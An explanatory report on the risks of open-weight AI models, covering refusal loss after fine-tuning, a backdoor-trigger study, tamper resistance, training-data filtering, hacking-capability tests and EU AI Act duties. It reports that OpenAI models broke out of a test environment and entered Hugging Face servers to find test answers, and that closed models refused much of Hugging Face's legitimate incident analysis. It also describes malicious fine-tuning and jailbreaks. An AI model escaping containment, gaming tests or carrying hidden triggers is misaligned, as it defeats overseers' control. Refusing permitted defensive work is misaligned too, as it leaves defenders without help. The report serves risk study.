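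*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) suggests also checking whether the harmful answers are specific and convincing enough to cause harm or are incoherent, whether the model ever responds harmfully to a harmless request, and whether the problem is confined to one subject.

The shop should ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and repeat the test several times. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data with different random starting values. After four passes through the data, one version complied with 73% of unsafe instructions and another with 82%. Even a single model gave different results when they repeated the test, because software normally picks each token partly at random.

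The test also needs enough questions. A model that complies with 5% of harmful requests has a 21% chance of refusing all 30 in a 30-request test. With 100 requests, the chance is about 0.6%.

If the model fails, the shop can add examples of refusals to its training data, put a filter in front of the model, or choose a different base model. Han and Takahashi propose another option, a small add-on that strengthens refusals without retraining. It raised the Llama models' safety by an average of 8.5 points, more than they had lost, with little effect on general ability or on how often they refused harmless requests. The trade-off between safety and these side effects was sharper for Qwen. The shop needs to test again after any of these changes.

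### Flaws that spread through shared models

A flaw in a popular open model can affect every product built on it. Tse and colleagues warn that biases and security weaknesses in a few widely used models could make many products fail in the same way.

A developer cannot make users of an open-weight model install a fix. If researchers discover wording that makes a base model ignore a business's instructions, the developer can publish corrected weights. But a software supplier that fine-tuned the old version then has to train and test again, a hosting company has to load the new version, and a shop running its own copy has to learn that there is one. Any of them may decide that the old version works well enough, so it can remain in use for years after the fix.

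One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can examine the model for flaws and write their own corrections. Han and Takahashi's add-on is one such correction, although it too helps only the firms that install it.

Repeated modification adds to the problem, because each person who modifies a model can introduce a new flaw or pass on an old one. Casper and colleagues point out that long chains of modification also make it harder to tell who is responsible for harm. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help identify the products a flaw affects.

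Someone in the supply chain may also plant a flaw on purpose. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a hidden trigger. The model gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A firm's own tests would probably miss such a flaw, so it also matters whether the firm trusts the people who made the model.

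### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can try to make the weights harder to alter through tamper-resistant training, which is further training of the finished model meant to make it harder for later fine-tuning to restore unwanted knowledge or behaviour. Inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers test the methods, even the best last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, far fewer than the 2,298 steps in Mastercard's ordinary training run.

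Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge such problems in their opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but think it is far too early to dismiss the approach. The underlying difficulty is that knowledge a model gains during its main training is hard to remove fully. Later training mostly hides the knowledge, and more training can uncover it. Researchers have therefore turned to what the model learns in the first place.

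### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small language model to select which of those to keep. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

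The researchers tested fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than earlier methods withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a leading form of tamper-resistant training. Filtering could therefore also keep honest firms from accidentally restoring dangerous knowledge.

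O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think finding good training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The dataset and tests they used as a stand-in for dangerous material cost their makers more than $200,000. Nobody has established how much this expense would hold back a determined group.

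Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied to it later. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers note that people who can find the right passage may not need the model much. But a model might still help them understand what they find. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at searching for information about it.

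Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably stop a model from using toxic language or agreeing to harmful requests, so it cannot replace training the model to refuse. It is also difficult to apply to computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on the details, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

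Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering individual tokens from training data with filtering whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

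Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated training that pushed a 1-billion-weight model away from medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. This took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. It remains unknown how well the method would resist attempts to restore dangerous knowledge in a leading model.

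Developers already filter the training data for models of biological sequences. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had yet tested how well filtering resists tampering in models of this kind.

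### Removing modules before release

With filtering, a developer that wants to sell a full model to approved laboratories and publish a safer one has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get both from a single training run.

They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the modified part of a layer is

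h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

Here x is the input, E₁ is the core that handles general knowledge, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in the closed version.

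Roland and colleagues tested the method on models with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One modular model closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth as much training. In further tests, modular models with up to 5 billion weights matched filtered models about as closely.

When half of the training text had no subject labels, the method left the model knowing less about the subjects whose modules were off than filtering did. On those subjects, it performed like an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while a model trained on filtered text performed like one that had completed 85%. Even at 60%, the model kept considerable knowledge of those subjects.

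In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But Roland and colleagues do not know how the method interacts with the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, or whether it works on models as large as frontier models. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly. The attempts to restore deleted knowledge used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect that people with much more text or computing power could recover part of it.

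## How much danger one more release adds

No method yet tested on a leading model reliably stops people from restoring capabilities that the developer trained out or left out. A developer should therefore assume that some users will be able to use everything the model is capable of. How much harm the release adds depends on what those users could already do without the model.

### Marginal risk and total risk

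The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack would cause $100 million in damage and has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The expected harm is $10 million. If publishing a model raises the chance to 10.2%, the expected harm rises to $10.2 million, so the release's marginal risk is $200,000.

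A model's total risk also counts the harm that attackers would have done anyway with another tool. If the new model played a part in half of these attacks, its total risk would be $5.1 million, about 25 times its marginal risk. Quoting the total can make a release that adds little risk look dangerous. But the overall risk may still be high even if this release barely changes it.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, credits the concept to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues on open models. Zhang warns that the results can mislead, because people comparing them must agree on what would happen without the release, which is often hard to establish.

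How much danger the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro added depends on which model it is compared with. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what is freely available. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks. That was a large increase over the 33.3% solved by its predecessor, Kimi K3, but DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so by this measure the release added nothing to what open models could do. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, so the cuts took the model from slightly above V4.1-Flash to slightly below it.

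DeepSeek's model is the better baseline because attackers could also download it. But the comparison relies on a single test, which Moonshot designed and ran itself.

### The argument that most releases add little

People who think most releases are safe usually rely on three premises:

1. Tools about as capable already exist.
2. Attackers can get those tools.
3. Attackers are held back by something other than the lack of a better model.

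A new model adds little danger if attackers already have an equally good tool, whatever else they lack. It also adds little if they lack something that no model can supply, such as a laboratory, even when the model has no equal. To show that a release is dangerous, a critic has to show both that the model is better than anything attackers can already get and that they could do more damage with it.

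### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested this argument on its model gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, and the model came out on 5 August.

Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore modified the model themselves to make it as harmful as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

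The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, the team also trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, it trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

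Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but mostly by small margins. On four more tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

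The hacking practice helped very little. Every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The failures came mostly from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them, which would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

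The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capability open models already offered, but would not substantially advance it.

The team gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models, which biased the comparison towards finding a larger added risk. This makes the small marginal risk it found more believable. The estimate of gpt-oss's absolute capabilities is less reliable, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team didn't try putting back the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although its method is stricter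 than counting refusals and other developers could copy it.

### Hacking ability in 2026

The finding that open models could not carry out an attack on a network was out of date within a year. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The institute used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the ranges as those released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

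CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

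K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. On 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Similarly, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the hardest set.

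Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The average lag on Epoch's general index is four months, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other areas.

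Then, in December, an open model caught up with one that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new ranges. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi succeeded once on a harder version and Mythos 5 not at all. Differences this small could be luck, so the results support calling Kimi comparable to Mythos 5 but not better. Neither model completed the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

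| Test | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Best of February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, ranges, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index, October | GLM-5.3 | Best of 6 to 7 months before | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 5 months |

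The estimates come from different tests and different models, so the table does not show a trend within 2026. AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held while open models had become more capable. Even if the gap stays steady, the danger can grow each month because both kinds of model are improving.

### Whether the argument holds for cyberattacks

Some closed models are at least as capable as the best open ones, but they are a fair baseline only if attackers can use them for attacks. The official tests often switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but that the same tricks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards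 on.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and chose which tricks to use. People can also get around the safeguards on closed models. In June, Anthropic's own partners reported ways to do so on its newest system. But AISI's experience with open models supports the general point. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it.

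The more useful baseline is therefore the best model that is already open. Most releases only match their open rivals, so they add little for attackers. The added risk from GLM-5.3 is harder to dismiss, because CAISI tested it in September and found it was the most capable open model at hacking at the time.

Whether a better model would let attackers do more depends on who they are. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A government's hacking unit already has all six, so a model mainly saves it labour. A criminal with money and time but little skill gains far more from a model that can carry out an attack by itself.

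Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In AISI's tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

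The simulated networks in these controlled tests were easier to attack than many real ones. No staff watched for intruders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and in the 32-step test it started with a foothold inside the network. AISI cautions that success does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network. Few small businesses employ anyone to watch for intruders, so this caveat offers them limited reassurance.

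The claim that cyberattackers need something other than a better model was fairly convincing in August 2025 but is much weaker now. The case for a particular release depends mainly on whether an equally capable model is already open.

### Biology

In biology too, attackers can already get a capable open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Another open model of the same ability would add little to the danger, but a clearly better one might add more.

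The strongest reason to doubt that models matter much here is that a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Even after malicious training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. But Zhang notes that the best models of 2025 came within five percentage points of the experts on OpenAI's questions about practical know-how.

Written tests cannot settle whether a novice with a model could do the laboratory work. To find out, researchers would have to give a model to some novices and not to others, and compare how the two groups did on a harmless stand-in task. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss instead relied on automated tests, most of them harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

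Developers are also finding it harder to rule out the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

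This uncertainty matters more for pandemics than for hacking because the possible damage is greater. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a release raised its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The marginal risk would be $100 million, 500 times that in the cyberattack example. No test could detect so small a change in probability, so test scores can't settle a disagreement between someone who thinks the release adds this much risk and someone who thinks it adds none.

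### A small firm's classifier

The argument is strongest for the kind of model a small business would make. Suppose the shop with 500 messages a day fine-tunes a small open model to sort them into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and then publishes the result. The base model is already public, so anyone who wanted its general abilities could download it. The shop's training adds only the ability to sort a shop's messages, which attackers already have.

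Publishing the model could still do some harm of a more ordinary kind. The model might reproduce customers' details from the training examples. And if a firm published its fraud-detection model, a fraudster could try different wordings on their own computer until one got through. Both problems are good reasons to check a model before sharing it, or to keep it private. Neither depends on how close the base model is to the frontier, and a test for weapons knowledge would not detect them.

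### Misuse outside the laboratory

Documented cases of attackers using open models are much rarer than tests. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported one involving malicious software called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug sent requests to Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's API, then ran the commands the model returned to collect documents and information about the infected computer.

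The marginal risk in that case looks small. APT28 has programmers who could have written the same commands in advance. The attackers also used a hosted copy of the model, so the host could have cut them off.

The malicious software projects that 10a Labs found on GitHub are broader evidence that people are building tools for fraud and malware on open models. The findings don't establish how many victims the tools have had or whether their makers would otherwise have used something else.

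The scarcity of known cases is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI publishes reports about customers who try to write malware, but nobody can compile such reports for models that people run themselves. Investigators may find a malicious program and never learn which model helped write it. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, or open ones that attackers used through a host, even if criminals prefer to run their own.

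The models with autonomous hacking ability are also very new. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, which has left little time for attackers to use them, victims to notice an attack and investigators to report it.

### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues raised an objection to their own approach. If every developer checks only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

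Suppose each of ten releases raises expected harm by 2% over what it was before. The increases compound:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

Ten releases that each raise expected harm by 2% together raise it by about 22%. In the earlier example, expected harm would grow from $10 million to about $12.2 million. A rule that permitted any release adding less than 5% to the expected harm from the model before it would allow all ten. If the increase were measured from the starting point instead, the rule would block the third release, because 1.02³ is about 1.06.

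The calculation assumes that each model lets attackers do something new. If the ten were interchangeable, an attacker would need only one, and the other nine would add no danger. Actual releases fall between these two cases. Many duplicate each other, but open models failed every simulated network in OpenAI's 2025 tests, completed a 32-step attack in July 2026 and matched Mythos 5 by December. The networks differed, so the progress is hard to measure exactly, but no single release accounts for all of it.

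The harm a release adds also depends on how soon a competitor would publish an equal model. Suppose a model without safeguards causes $1 million of expected harm a month, and a rival would publish an equal one in five months anyway. Releasing it now adds $5 million of expected harm, because after five months the harm would occur either way. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the release adds about $500,000. Each developer can then truthfully say that holding back would achieve little, and all of them publish. A developer acting alone cannot solve this problem, which is the main reason to look at total risk as well as added risk and to consider rules that apply to everyone.

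Because open models lag behind closed ones, today's closed models give the most practical warning of what later open releases will be able to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027, according to Martin. A developer or government can judge now whether it would be acceptable to let anyone have models that capable, before an open release reaches that level.

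### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

A release can also reduce expected harm, if people use the model to find and fix weaknesses. In July 2026, many technology companies signed an open letter in which they claimed that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. If they are right, the marginal risk of some releases is negative.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in his company's July statement. He agreed with much of the letter, and Anthropic considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop and produce Covid-19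 vaccines showed.

The difference in speed is real, however soon a model could give such help. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Amodei raised this difference as a worry rather than a finding, and wanted testing before release to settle such questions. His company sells closed models, just as many of the letter's signatories profit from open ones.

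Defenders are better placed in computing, but their job is still hard. Zhang points out that a defender has to guard against every weakness while an attacker needs only one, and cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The Firefox experiment shows one reason, because attackers could still get in after defenders had written the fixes but before users received them. A small firm that installs updates late stays exposed for longer.

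Who gets a model first may therefore matter more than how many people get it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws but probably not to install the fixes on most computers.

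In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks it is too late to keep such abilities from attackers, and attributes the same view to the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If so, keeping strong tools from defenders only makes things worse. This is a good argument for giving defenders the best models available, but a weaker one for publishing the next, more capable model, which attackers do not yet have.

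### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the claim about defenders. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had made them less likely to refuse. The models broke out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July to look for the test answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

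Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to work out what the intruder had done, but the models "refused a large part of that work", Fortune (2026) reports. The investigators had to submit many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and The Stack quotes them as saying that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests. From the text alone, such requests can look much like those of someone preparing an attack.

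The team switched to the open model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that this let the team analyse the malicious code without safety restrictions. Running the model locally also kept the evidence within the company, which matters when the logs may contain passwords or customers' data.

The incident is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when closed models fail to. Closed models carried out the intrusion, so the incident also shows that keeping weights private does not prevent serious accidents. Hugging Face distributes open models and so benefits from these conclusions, but Fortune's account names the closed models, and Anthropic could dispute that account if it were wrong.

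The case is weaker evidence on whether GLM-5.2's release did more good than harm overall. The model was useful to the investigators because it would handle malicious code, which makes it equally useful to criminals, whose successes are harder to count. The investigators used GLM-5.2 less than a month after its release, but they needed only a model that was competent at reading logs and would not refuse, not the most capable one available.

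Closed developers could remove part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration would suit a large security company better than a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night and has not registered. An open model that is already installed and tested would serve that firm, or the contractor it calls, better.

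## Legal duties of developers and of firms that modify models

A law can require developers to document, test and report on their models without forbidding them to publish the weights. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties fall on the few companies that train large models. A small firm that fine-tunes one of these models has almost no legal duties for the fine-tuning itself, though it may have considerable duties for how it uses the resulting model.

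### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into products. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its "provider". Uploading weights to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting them on the market, wherever the developer is based, so the rules apply to both Moonshot in China and Mistral in France. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left model providers' main duties unchanged.

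The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or produce images or video from a written description. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as many. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

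The table shows each party's duties. The basic duties come from *Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's published version, which includes the July amendments.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
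| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning behind the exemptions in the open-source column is that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use is already fairly transparent. The last two of the five basic duties still apply because published weights reveal little about what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright.

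This relief can leave small firms with less reliable information about the models they use. A software company that builds on a closed model is entitled to documentation of what the model can and cannot do, but one that builds on a qualifying open model must rely on whatever the developer chose to publish, which for many models on Hugging Face is incomplete or wrong.

A firm should also check whether the licence excludes the EU. Suppose a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A ten-person start-up that did this would be breaking the licence and could also have to document a model it did not train.

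### Which licences qualify

This relief depends on the licence, and many open-weight models do not qualify. The European Commission requires that anyone may obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence allows all of that. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include extra licensing above a certain number of users and separate commercial licences for specific uses. Kimi K3 and Ergo probably do not qualify, because their licences contain $20 million revenue thresholds. MiniMax's M2.7 clearly does not qualify, because it is free only for non-commercial use.

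It is less clear how the Commission would classify Kimi K2's licence, which required only large companies to display the model's name. The Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer, but its examples do not cover a credit requirement that applies only above a certain company size.

The Commission's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. It does not require training code or details of the data. It also allows licences to forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

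A developer also loses the relief if people can use the model only on the developer's own paid platform or have to buy support to get access. Collecting personal data from people who download the model counts as payment too, unless the developer uses the data only for security. The developer may verify its users' identities, but it may not unfairly turn them away because of their country of origin.

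### Why the relief ends for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimated that training one cost tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed the threshold, even if training has not finished.

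A common estimate of the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or weight, to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. For a mixture of experts, only the weights that process each token count. Ergo uses 55 billion of them, so it would cross the line after about 30 trillion tokens of training:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ tokens

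The open-source exception does not cover models with systemic risk, because the exception rests on transparency and publishing a model's weights does not reduce the capabilities that create the risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives the Act's position that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model. The Commission's *General FAQ* also lists open-source models among those that carry the additional duties.

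Testing before release is more important for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot fix every copy of an open model after releasing it. Openness may reduce danger by letting outsiders find flaws, but they usually find them after the release.

A better objection is that the number of operations used in training is a crude measure of danger. The same number produces a more capable model each year, and a model trained on a larger one's outputs can be more capable than its own number would suggest. The Act partly allows for this because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

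A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, so the developer of an open model would have a reasonable case if the model trailed the leaders by a year, but a weak one if it trailed by two months. The provider has to prove its claim and cannot rely on its safeguards to do so. A dangerous model still counts as having systemic risk even if it is good at refusing harmful requests. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because people can remove their refusals cheaply.

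Some of the duties fit open-weight models badly. Providers must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model is on the market, but the developer cannot correct copies that others have downloaded. The duty to protect the model from theft matters only until the developer publishes the weights.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, can demand documents and order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Such an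 order could stop the developer from offering an open model, and large hosting companies would probably drop it too, but firms that had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says supervision was very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to be ready.

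The EU's AI Office has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, including one for firms that build on a model and think its provider has broken the rules. These channels may be the most useful part of the system for a small software company, which could not afford to take on a large developer alone. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

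The Act extends the compliance deadline to 2 August 2027 for models that providers released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act does not define when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. If every fine-tuned model had a new provider, hundreds of thousands of people on Hugging Face would have to provide documents to the EU. The European Commission therefore counts a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

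Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the estimate above, this took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

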